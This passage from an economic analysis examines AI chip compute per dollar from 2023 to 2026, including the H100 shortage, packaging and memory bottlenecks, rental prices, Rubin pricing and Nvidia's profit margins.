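US export controls also contributed to the flat period. Nvidia designed the H20, a heavily downgraded relative of the H100, for customers in China, who paid about $12,000 for it. In this series it delivers roughly a third as much compute per dollar as the H100. The H20 accounted for 10% of worldwide spending in the second quarter of 2024, and compute per dollar would have been 8% higher without it. Growth from early 2023 to that quarter would then have been about 12% a year, still far below normal.

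### Number formats

Multiplying speed by bits works well when a chip performs twice as many operations each time the number of bits is halved. According to Epoch AI, most chips do. The GB300 is an important exception, because it is as fast as the GB200 at 8 bits but about 50% faster at 4 bits. The series counts the faster 4-bit arithmetic as a 50% improvement at every precision. At 8 bits, the GB300 offers 14% less compute per dollar than the GB200 because it costs more.

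Older chips such as Google's TPU v4 create the opposite problem. The TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so counting bit-operations rates it twice as high as counting 8-bit operations would. It had a noticeable share of the market only in early 2023.

Correcting for both effects changes the picture somewhat:

- **In 2023**, compute grew 4.6-fold instead of fourfold, and compute per dollar rose by 12% instead of falling slightly.
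- **In 2025**, the gain in compute per dollar between the fourth quarters was 47% instead of 80%.
- **Over all 12 quarters**, the fitted growth rate falls from 49% to about 44% a year.

The correction also explains an apparent conflict between two of Epoch AI's estimates. The price-performance data imply that buyers obtained 3.1 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.7-fold. Counting the GB300 at 8 bits lowers the first figure to 2.7 as well.

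The value of the 4-bit speed depends on whether buyers use it. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to spread widely in the past. At that pace, 4-bit training would not be common on Blackwell chips until about 2028, when many buyers will have moved on to newer chips. Imprecise numbers do less harm in serving a finished model than in training one, so the extra speed is probably worth more for serving.

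A size measured in FLOP has a different bias, because it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer who switches a training run from 16 to 8 bits can therefore get almost twice the FLOP from the same chips. The price-performance series doesn't count this increase, so it understates what developers gained. Epoch AI believes that the major laboratories now use 8-bit formats widely in training. Gains from smaller formats can't continue for long, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to go lower.

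One way to avoid these complications is to compare chips in a single format, as Our World in Data does with 32-bit speed. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips had grown 36% a year, with additional gains from new formats and specialized circuits. But a fixed format eventually stops matching how people use the chips. For the years since 2023, 8 bits is a sensible compromise.

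### Compute lost and recovered

The ranges below estimate the effect of the flat period. They compare the compute buyers actually got with what the same quarterly spending would have bought if compute per dollar had risen by 32% to 41% a year from its early 2023 level. The first number in each range uses the slower historical rate, 32%.

| Compared with the usual rate of improvement | In bit-operations | In 8-bit operations |
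|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar in Q2 2024 | 25% to 31% lower | 14% to 21% lower |
| Compute bought in 2023 and 2024 | 20% to 26% lower | 8% to 16% lower |
| Compute per dollar in Q4 2025 | 18% higher to 1% lower | 10% higher to 8% lower |
| Compute bought from 2023 to 2025 | 2% higher to 10% lower | 7% higher to 7% lower |

In the first two years, buyers missed out on between 600,000 and 2.3 million H100-equivalents. They bought about 6.3 million. The range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on the first quarter of 2023, when sales were small and Google's older chips had a large effect on the average.

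Blackwell then made up most or all of the loss. On the slower path, compute per dollar was back to normal by the first quarter of 2025. Buyers also spent much more in 2025 than in the two previous years, so the better value they got that year outweighed the earlier poor value. *What you need to know about AI chips* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing chip generations: performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and Epoch AI finds that Blackwell continues this pattern.

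These shortfalls measure how much less each dollar bought, but they don't show that lower prices would have produced more chips. If factories were already making as many H100s as they could, a price cut would have saved buyers money without increasing the number of chips.

### Prices that hide scarcity

The series' accuracy depends on its prices, and one price per chip can't reflect a shortage that raises prices for a few months. The H100's price in the series changes only on 1 January. The chip's performance per dollar rises from 0.80 in early 2023 to 0.89 in mid-2024 entirely because of the assumed price cut and the adjustment for inflation.

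Epoch AI has particularly little evidence for its estimate that an H100 cost between $27,000 and $35,000 in 2023. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the company earned $100 billion from its 4 million Hopper chips, an average of $25,000 each. Both totals look rounded, and they cover three years, so the average is a poor guide to prices in the months when chips were hardest to get. Epoch AI's own revenue estimates suggest an average closer to $30,000.

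If buyers paid $35,000 in 2023, compute per dollar fell by about 8% during that year instead of 2%. For 2024, the series may instead understate compute per dollar. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100's price at $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, after a recent cut. At $22,000 instead of $28,000, compute per dollar in the third quarter would be 18% higher than the series shows. Improvement since early 2023 would then be about 20% a year, which is still slow by historical standards. The flat period is therefore probably real, but compute per dollar may have grown faster than the published 6%. Rental and resale prices respond faster to a shortage, so they are a better guide to those months.

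Sources roughly agree on Blackwell prices. Huang said before launch that a B200 would cost between $30,000 and $40,000, and Epoch AI used analysts' prices for complete racks to estimate $33,000 to $42,000 for each GB200. Its estimate for the GB300 is $38,000 to $49,000. Even at $42,000, a GB200 would give about 70% more compute per dollar than an H100 did in 2024.

Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI uses the prices they pay their manufacturing partners, about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $4,000 for a Trainium2. The price of an Nvidia chip also includes Nvidia's profit. At these prices, the TPU v6e gives more than three times as much compute per dollar as a GB200, but nobody outside Google could buy it at that price.

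The TPU's cost advantage is much smaller for customers who rent. SemiAnalysis compared the total cost of owning servers with Google's newer TPUv7 and with the GB200, which have similar peak speeds. According to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, the TPUv7 servers cost 44% less for Google but only about 30% less for Anthropic, which rents from Google. These figures include more than the chips, so they don't give a corrected chip price. They suggest that an outside customer gets perhaps 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar from a TPU, compared with the almost three times implied by chip prices alone.

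This raises the level of the series more than its growth. Among the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, compute per dollar rose 2.8-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. An error in the number of custom chips as large as the one that Epoch AI (2026) corrected in its Trainium2 count would change compute per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 by less than 2%.

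### Peak speed and useful work

Utilization, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, affects the growth of compute per dollar only if it changes from one chip generation to the next. If a new chip runs at 30% of its peak and the old one ran at 40%, each dollar buys a quarter less useful compute than it would have at 40%, so an expected doubling becomes a 1.5-fold gain. Such a drop is a real risk early in a chip's life, because performance depends on software and on the network between chips.

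When companies use chips to serve models, the specifications can understate how much the chips produce. By its specifications, a GB300 performs only 26% more 8-bit operations per watt than an H100, because it is 2.5 times as fast but can draw twice the power. Yet in an Nvidia blog post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports that GB300 racks produce up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro as an agent. Much of the difference comes from connecting 72 chips so closely that they can share the work and memory of a single large model.

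"Up to" refers to the most favorable operating conditions, so the average gain is smaller. The measurements also don't cover training, so a company that bought Blackwell chips to serve its customers may have gained much more than the price-performance series shows, without making its training runs any cheaper than the series implies.

### Rubin

Rubin began shipping in 2026, after the end of the series. The most detailed public price comes from June 2026 estimates by analysts at Bernstein Research, reported in Chinese by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* They put a Rubin chip at about $55,000 and a 72-chip rack at 3.5 times the speed of its Blackwell predecessor. The article describes the same speeds as 8-bit in one place and 16-bit in another, but the Blackwell figure matches the GB200's 4-bit speed. The ratio is still informative if both speeds use the same format.

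At $55,000, Rubin would give about 2.4 times as much compute per dollar as the GB200. But Bernstein lists high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, as a separate cost of about $15,000 per chip, while the Blackwell price includes it. A fairer price may therefore be $70,000, which would lower the ratio to 1.9. The two generations are about two years apart, so compute per dollar would improve by 36% to 53% a year. That looks normal or slightly better than normal for a new generation.

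The gain over the GB300, which most Nvidia customers were buying by late 2025, depends on the number format. It is 1.4- to 1.8-fold at 4 bits, where the GB300 is strong, and 2.1- to 2.7-fold at 8 bits.

Prices for complete racks are less encouraging. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a GB300 rack and $6 million to $9 million for a Rubin rack. At $9 million, a Rubin rack would provide, per dollar, hardly any more 4-bit compute than a GB300 rack but over 50% more 8-bit compute. Bernstein's total is $9.1 million, including about $3.2 million for memory and storage, so buyers can no longer learn most of what they need to know about the cost of compute from the chip's price.

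Nvidia advertises much larger gains for serving models. In July 2026 it said that a Rubin rack would produce tokens at about a tenth of the GB200's cost (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). A month later, Koparkar said the cost would be up to 35 times lower than with the newer GB300. Rubin's advantage over the newer chip should be smaller, so the two claims almost certainly describe different tasks. The August figure comes from recorded coding sessions in which agents work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, a task that relies heavily on memory and communication between chips. The gain for a training run should be much closer to the 3.5-fold increase in peak speed, less whatever Nvidia and its memory suppliers add to the price.

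## The GPU shortage of 2023–2024 and what scarcity does to spending

For much of 2023, the list price of an H100 mattered less than whether a buyer could get one. The shortage is the most obvious possible explanation for that year's flat compute per dollar, because buyers competing for a limited number of chips can push up the price without getting many more of them.

### How the shortage arose

ChatGPT came out as Nvidia was starting to ship the H100. By the following summer, cloud companies, established AI developers and new startups wanted the same chip. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, used conversations with cloud executives and founders to estimate how many H100s different companies wanted. OpenAI might want 50,000, each big cloud company 30,000, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave 100,000 together. The estimates added up to about 432,000 chips, or $15 billion at $35,000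 each. Nvidia's data center business had taken in $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in April. The total is rough and counts some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the developer who would rent them.

Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors on silicon discs called wafers, then joins each one to stacks of high-bandwidth memory using a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS. The processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which connects them with dense wiring too fine for ordinary packaging.

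Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, said packaging was the main bottleneck and denied that TSMC's wafer production or misjudged demand had caused the shortage, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). Nvidia had a motive to deny misjudging demand, but TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, also blamed packaging. In September 2023, Shilov's *TSMC* reported that Liu expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. Packaging orders had tripled, and Liu said TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI GPU Shortage Could Last Till 2025 Due To Supply Constraints*.

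Memory was also in short supply. The main version of the H100 uses a type called HBM3, and in July 2023 only South Korea's SK Hynix was shipping it in volume, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023). Samsung expected to start in the second half of the year. Micron was further behind because it had backed a competing technology until 2018.

Even with spare capacity at every stage, extra chips would have come late. Pascal estimated that an H100 took about six months from the start of production until it was ready for sale, so chips Nvidia ordered in March would have been ready in September.

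### Queues, favored customers and delayed products

At the height of the shortage, buyers waited as long as 11 months for an H100. Companies that wanted to rent hundreds or thousands of them found Microsoft's and Google's clouds effectively full and Amazon's nearly full. A startup that ordered 5,000 in August 2023 could expect 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest after about six months.

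OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a lack of GPUs was delaying the company's short-term plans, which included letting customers fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), selling dedicated capacity, accepting longer inputs and handling images as well as text. He also said that OpenAI would be glad if people used its products less. OpenAI was short of capacity for both training and serving customers, but Altman said he would choose more for serving customers. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft was making its own employees queue for GPUs. Altman's statements are good evidence that the shortage held back products, but weaker evidence that it held back frontier training runs, because the delayed plans he listed were products and services.

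Nvidia decided who got the chips. It gave each cloud company an allocation, which it could increase if the company brought a customer Nvidia liked, such as a promising startup. It also favored buyers who committed more money in advance. According to Pascal's figures, CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, had more H100s on order than Google's cloud. People in the industry suspected that Nvidia gave less to companies designing rival chips, such as Google and Amazon, but this was speculation.

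The shortage also led some companies to order chips they didn't yet need, because they feared they wouldn't be able to get them later. These orders made the shortage worse by lengthening the queue for everyone else.

Prices rose less than waiting times did. In August 2023, a single H100 card cost $30,000 to $32,000 on the open market, and a server with eight of the faster version cost $300,000 to $380,000, depending on its parts and the seller's margin. Scarcity probably accounted for part of that margin. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that tight supply in 2023 and 2024 let server makers charge much more for their part of the work.

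The queue shrank quickly in early 2024. UBS analysts put the wait at three to four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs eases to three to four months*. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so that wait was roughly the time needed to make the chip, with little queueing.

Greater output can explain only part of the improvement. TSMC packaged 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month in mid-2023, according to 3DTested's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands* (2023), and 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of the year. That growth alone would have cut an 11-month backlog to six or seven months. Buyers must also have placed fewer new orders or cancelled old ones, which suggests that some of the 2023 demand came from hoarding.

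### How much of the new spending becomes output

A small model shows how scarcity divides a rise in spending between more chips and higher prices. Supply elasticity, written e, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If e is constant, then

output = k × price^e

where k stands for the factories' capacity at a given price. Spending is price times output, so

spending = k × price^(1+e)

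If demand jumps while k stays the same, the logarithm of spending rises 1 + e times as much as the logarithm of price, and the logarithm of output rises e times as much as the logarithm of price. A fraction e/(1+e) of the logarithmic growth in spending therefore becomes higher output, and the remaining 1/(1+e) becomes a higher price. The table shows this split for a fourfold rise in spending, about what happened to AI chip purchases during 2023.

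| Supply elasticity | Share of spending growth that becomes output | Output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 75% | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

If e is 0.5, buyers who spend four times as much get only 60% more chips, and most of the extra money goes to the seller and its suppliers. If e is 3, the same increase in spending gets them nearly three times as many chips as before.

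Epoch AI's price-performance data allow a rough estimate for 2023. Buyers' compute grew fourfold that year, but it would have grown 5.1- to 5.3-fold for the same spending if price-performance had improved at its usual rate, so each unit of compute cost 28% to 33% more than it normally would have. On a logarithmic scale, this extra cost accounts for 17% to 20% of the growth in spending, which implies an elasticity of 4 to 5. Counting 8-bit operations instead of bit-operations raises the elasticity to between 9 and 13.

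These figures probably overstate how much factories respond to price. TSMC was already expanding, so k grew during the year, and the calculation wrongly counts that growth as a response to higher prices. The data would also miss a temporary spike in the H100's price. Even so, the calculation makes the more pessimistic rows of the table hard to defend for 2023. With an elasticity of 1, compute would have had to cost twice as much as normal by the end of the year.

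Elasticity also depends on how long suppliers have to respond. In 2023, TSMC planned to double its mid-year packaging capacity by the end of 2024. By then, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses, it was packaging 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, more than four times the mid-2023 level. Buyers could get only what TSMC had already prepared to make within a few months, but 18 months was long enough for their spending to fund new production lines.

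### What happens when the seller doesn't raise the price

In the model, the price rises until demand equals supply. A seller who charges less than that price has to ration the goods. Pascal wrote that Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but that whether a company got H100s ultimately depended on whom Nvidia preferred to supply.

Suppose Nvidia can ship 100 chips a month and buyers want 125 at $30,000 each. This is the ratio implied by Liu's 80%, although he was speaking of all TSMC's packaging customers. If each 1% increase in price reduces demand by 1%, the market clears at $37,500. If it reduces demand by only 0.5%, the market clears at about $46,900. If Nvidia keeps charging $30,000, spending stays at $3 million a month and the backlog grows by 25 orders a month.

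When sellers ration chips, buyers spend less than they would on the same number of chips at the market-clearing price, but they have to wait for them. Measured compute per dollar leaves out the wait, so it looks better than what buyers experience. The scarcity should still be visible wherever people can trade chips freely, mainly in resale and rental prices.

In this example, the queue grows by only three months' worth of output in a year. Waits of up to 11 months mean either that demand for the H100 exceeded supply by much more than Liu's figure suggests, or that many orders were duplicates or precautions.

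### H100 rents from 2023 to early 2026

Rental prices are the best record of scarcity, since they can change from week to week. The research firm SemiAnalysis has surveyed the market since 2023 and now asks more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers each month what H100s cost to rent on a one-year contract. It publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks it against actual transactions. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the market, since it arranges some rentals and sells its detailed data, but it has published its method and a long price history.

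SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second measure, an average of prices across the cloud market that gives the hyperscalers the most weight. All prices in the table are per chip-hour.

| Period | One-year contract (middle of range) | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Q1 2024 | $2.80 | $5.78 |
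| Q2 2024 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Q4 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | – |

Contract rents hardly fell in 2023. Their steepest quarterly drop, 16%, came in the second quarter of 2024, soon after UBS reported shorter waits. The composite price was more than twice the contract price in the second half of 2023 but about 1.7 times the contract price by October 2025, so renters without long contracts paid a smaller premium.

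The long fall in rent, from $3.05 to $1.70 by October 2025, was no faster than normal. Improvements in compute per dollar usually cut the price of a unit of compute by 24% to 29% a year. At that rate, the rent would have fallen to between $1.29 and $1.52, so the actual rent was 12% to 32% higher than expected.

Rents can also be used to check how far below the clearing price Nvidia sold the H100 in 2023. A cloud company that paid $370,000 for an eight-chip server spent about $46,000 per chip. If it rented out every chip on one-year contracts from late 2023, it would have received about $26,000 per chip in the first year, $19,000 in the second and $15,000 in the third. The total of $60,000 is only 30% more than the purchase price, before electricity, hosting and interest. This was a decent investment, but the company would have earned much more if the clearing price had stayed far above the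 list price for years, so any large discount must have been short-lived.

Owners who kept their servers did better because resale values stayed fairly high. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* reports a median asking price of $246,000 for a refurbished eight-chip H100 server in 2026, about two-thirds of the 2023 price of a new one. Buyers may pay less than the asking price.

The rent increase in early 2026 was new. Contract prices for a chip more than three years old rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. By April they were 1.8 to 2.2 times what they would have been if prices had declined normally since early 2023. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for AI agents, especially for programming, and for image and video generation. Higher memory prices pushed rents up further, because server makers raised their own prices so sharply that some cloud companies postponed or canceled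 new installations.

Meanwhile, the composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.83. Cloud companies that rent by the hour usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, so a rise in demand uses up their available chips before it raises prices. From February, hourly H100 capacity was sold out at the posted price. Half the companies that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had none. Some customers sublet parts of the clusters they had rented, and others bid $14 an hour for newer B200s on Amazon's cloud. The composite index therefore did not reflect the shortage, just as Nvidia's list prices had not in 2023.

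The rental market illustrates an elasticity near zero. Cloud companies can't produce more H100s in a month, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When demand rose, nearly all the extra spending on new contracts went to higher rents.

Few frontier developers paid those rents on most of their compute. They usually rent large clusters for four or five years at a price fixed in advance, while one-year contracts serve smaller customers and large customers who need extra capacity. The one-year rent is therefore a better measure of the cost of one more chip than of the average cost of a training run.

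### Packaging and memory, not processors

In 2025, packaging and memory still limited how many AI chips the industry could make. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. Epoch multiplied the number of chips by the processor area, memory and packaging each one needs, added chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and allowed for the weeks between each production step and shipment.

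The reason these shares matter follows from the model. When a group of buyers takes a share s of a product, the supply available to that group can grow in two ways. Factories can make more, or other customers can give up some of theirs when the price rises. If d is the percentage by which the others cut their purchases for each 1% rise in price, the elasticity that the group faces is

e/s + d × (1 − s)/s

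Suppose that factories can't expand at all, so e is zero, and that d is 0.5. For processors, where s is 12%, AI companies face an elasticity of 3.7, because they can outbid the makers of phones and computers. For packaging and memory, where s is 90%, the elasticity is only 0.06, because there is almost nobody left to outbid. Output of these can grow only when suppliers build new capacity.

These shares depend on estimated chip sales and component prices, but errors in those estimates couldn't account for the gap between 12% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025, close to the end date Liu had predicted. The quarterly data start in 2024, so they don't cover the worst of the H100 shortage. As TSMC expanded, the four companies' share of its packaging fell to roughly 80% to 85%, and memory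 became the bottleneck.

New chips made the memory shortage worse because each one uses much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Chinese companies had been large buyers, taking an estimated 7 million memory stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone, just before US export controls cut them off. The controls freed some supply, but the four American companies soon absorbed it and used nearly all of the world's output in the second half of 2025.

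Epoch AI expects memory to remain scarce through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, which suggests that offering more for existing output isn't enough to solve the shortage. Processor supply may also become a tighter constraint, since Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process and AI chips are taking up a growing share of advanced production.

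### Token demand and the 2026 crunch

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the world's capacity to serve models with the demand for tokens. It models how fast Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate is adjusted to match 111 real test runs. If each request contained 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of long programming sessions, they could produce only 500 million.

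Capacity for a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across the industry, has been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9-fold a year, so even a fourfold surplus of capacity would disappear in about 15 months. For long programming sessions, there may already be no surplus. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

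The growth rates aren't strictly comparable. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the new tokens come from small, cheap models, and companies have cut their prices, which raises demand. Epoch AI predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive. It also noted that Anthropic had begun to lower customers' usage limits at peak hours, which is a form of rationing.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices in general plunged during the year while GPU rents rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that customers' spending on AI slowed sharply even though their usage surged. Token prices can fall while GPU rents rise if models need less computing for each useful answer but total use grows even faster. The slowdown in spending still weakens the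 case for an ever-tightening shortage, because developers can't bid up chip rents indefinitely if their customers stop spending more.

### Higher prices or later deliveries

The GPU shortage could have raised the price of compute, so that AI spending bought less of it, or it could have mainly delayed purchases while chip output grew as fast as the factories allowed.

For 2023 and 2024, most of the evidence favors delay. Compute probably cost about 30% extra at the end of 2023, and better chips had offset that by early 2025. Packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold grew faster, 3.6-fold and 2.8-fold, because newer chips provide more compute per packaged wafer. Paying Nvidia more in those years would have affected who got the chips more than how many there were.

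Delays can still hurt a buyer more than higher prices do. At fivefold growth a year, a 30% price increase sets a buyer back by two months. Waiting 11 months instead of four sets it back by seven, leaving it with only two-fifths of the compute it would otherwise have had. But this loss disappears once waiting times return to normal, as they did in early 2024, and Nvidia's favorite customers probably did not wait that long.

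The price explanation is stronger for 2026, at least for companies that rent. On 7 September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month, because companies that couldn't get newer chips were using old ones instead, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Prices were volatile and varied by measure. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). None of these figures is directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices.

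Rents for newer chips kept climbing into December. Сизов (2026) reports in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that the B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour on Ornn in three months, and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's index. New US rules had just stopped data centers from serving Chinese users with advanced chips. The head of one cloud company estimated that this might return a gigawatt of capacity to the market, but he considered that too little to cause a glut.

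Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, argues that the 2026 crunch is temporary because it came from sudden demand for a single use, software development, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centers is on the way. There are early signs of slack. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in The Information, cites brokers who said some startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic handed chips back to Elon Musk's SpaceX, and the rent for Blackwell chips fell from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per chip-hour. Even the lower figure is well above both B200 indexes, so the drop looks more like the end of an exceptional premium than the start of a glut.

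## Nvidia's profit margin

The shortage let Nvidia raise the premium it already charged for its data center chips. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making what it sold, is a rough measure of how much the premium rose.

### Gross margin and price

Gross margin is (price − cost) ÷ price. If m stands for the margin, then

price ÷ cost = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

At a 50% margin, buyers pay twice what the product cost to make, and at 75% they pay four times what it cost. An extra point of margin raises the price more when the margin is already high. If the cost stays the same, going from 50% to 60% raises the price by 25%, while going from 75% to 85% raises it by 67%.

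| Period | Gross margin | Price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | 64.9% | 2.8 |
| Year to January 2023 | 56.9% | 2.3 |
| Year to January 2024 | 72.7% | 3.7 |
| Year to January 2025 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| Year to January 2026 | 71.1% | 3.5 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 74.9% | 4.0 |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% | 3.4–3.6 |

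The low margin in the year to January 2023 had little to do with AI. Gaming revenue fell 27% to $9.1 billion, according to Nvidia (2023), and the company took charges against inventory that it no longer expected to sell at full value. These charges count toward the cost of revenue, even though they don't make chips more expensive to produce. Nvidia's total revenue barely changed that year, but its cost of revenue rose by $2.2 billion. The margin was 53.6% in the quarter to October 2022 and recovered to 63.3% in the next.

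Nvidia's price relative to cost rose by 40% between the year to January 2022 and the year to January 2025. Measured from the year to January 2023, the rise was 72%, but that is a worse baseline because it exaggerates the effect of the boom.

Most of the increase came quickly. Nvidia (2024) reported a margin of 76.0% for the quarter to January 2024, when H100s were hardest to get. The margin later dipped to 71.1% for the year to January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), again partly because of unsold goods. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government restricted exports of its H20 chip to China, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Without that charge, the margin would have been about 73%. The rest of the dip came from the switch to Blackwell, which Nvidia sells in larger, more complicated systems.

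Nvidia's profit margin was back at 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* includes the company's forecast of 71% to 72% for the following quarter. The forecast is lower because memory prices are rising.

### Why a higher margin can't flatten a trend

If Nvidia's margin rises from 65% to 75%, the price of a chip rises from 2.86 to 4 times its production cost. For a given production cost, the chip becomes 1.4 times as expensive, so each dollar buys 29% less compute. For a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year, this is a one-time delay of about two and a half months (log 1.4 ÷ log 5 = 0.21 years), after which compute grows as fast as before.

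Nvidia's margin could keep compute per dollar flat for years only if it kept rising. Chip performance per dollar usually improves by 32% to 41% a year, so Nvidia would have to raise its price relative to cost by the same percentage every year. Starting from 75%, its margin would need to reach 81% or 82% after one year, 86% or 87% after two, and about 95% after five. But its actual margin has stayed between 71% and 75% in every full fiscal year since early 2024.

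A single rise in Nvidia's price relative to cost can cancel out about a year of normal improvement in compute per dollar, and the timing suggests that this happened in 2023. The ratio of price to cost rose by about half between the quarter ending in January 2023 and the quarter ending in January 2024, and compute per dollar hardly changed during 2023. Compute per dollar began to improve again after the margin stopped rising. Nvidia's accounts support the view that its pricing helped cause the flat period, but they don't distinguish higher prices for the same kind of product from a shift toward more profitable products.

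The increase in Nvidia's margin still reduced how much compute buyers got for their money. Compute per dollar for Nvidia's main AI chips rose 2.8-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. If the margin had stayed at 65% and production costs had been the same, compute per dollar would have risen about 3.9-fold.

### The company's margin and the chip's margin

These calculations use the margin on everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards, networking equipment and complete racks. Data centers brought in 93% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The company-wide margin is therefore now fairly close to the data center margin, but in the year to January 2022 gaming was still about 46% of revenue.

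Gaming is less profitable, with a gross margin of 58.5% in the quarter to July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). If gaming had the same margin in the earlier year, the rest of Nvidia had a margin of about 70.5%. Removing the less profitable products from the July 2026 figures in the same way leaves about 76.3% for data centers. On those assumptions, the price of data center products relative to their cost rose by only 25%, and much of the apparent increase came from gaming cards becoming a smaller share of Nvidia's sales. Nobody outside the company knows the earlier gaming margin, so the 25% figure is more an illustration than an estimate.

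Racks distort the comparison the other way. Blackwood points out that racks combine processors, memory and networking, which have different cost structures. If Nvidia earns a lower margin on some of these parts than on its processors, its margin on processors is higher than its margin on data center products as a whole.

### What the chips cost to make

Nvidia doesn't publish the production cost of an H100 or a Blackwell chip. Epoch AI has estimated component costs for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, using financial disclosures, supplier filings and analyst reports. It multiplied each chip's component costs by the number produced and got a total of about $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025.

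Buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's price-performance data. Components cost about 18 cents per dollar of those purchases in 2024 and 27 cents in 2025. At Epoch AI's prices, a $28,000 H100 would contain about $5,000 of components at the 2024 share, and a $37,000 GB200 would contain about $10,000 at the 2025 share.

These are rough figures for several reasons:

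- Google's and Amazon's chips raise the average share, because their owners buy them at close to production cost.
- Manufacturers made some of the 2025 components for chips that they sold in 2026, which also raises the share.
- Chinese chips lower it, because the spending total includes them and the component total doesn't.
- The component costs leave out other expenses, such as testing.

Even so, they suggest that Nvidia's margin on an H100 was around 80%, somewhat above its company-wide margin.

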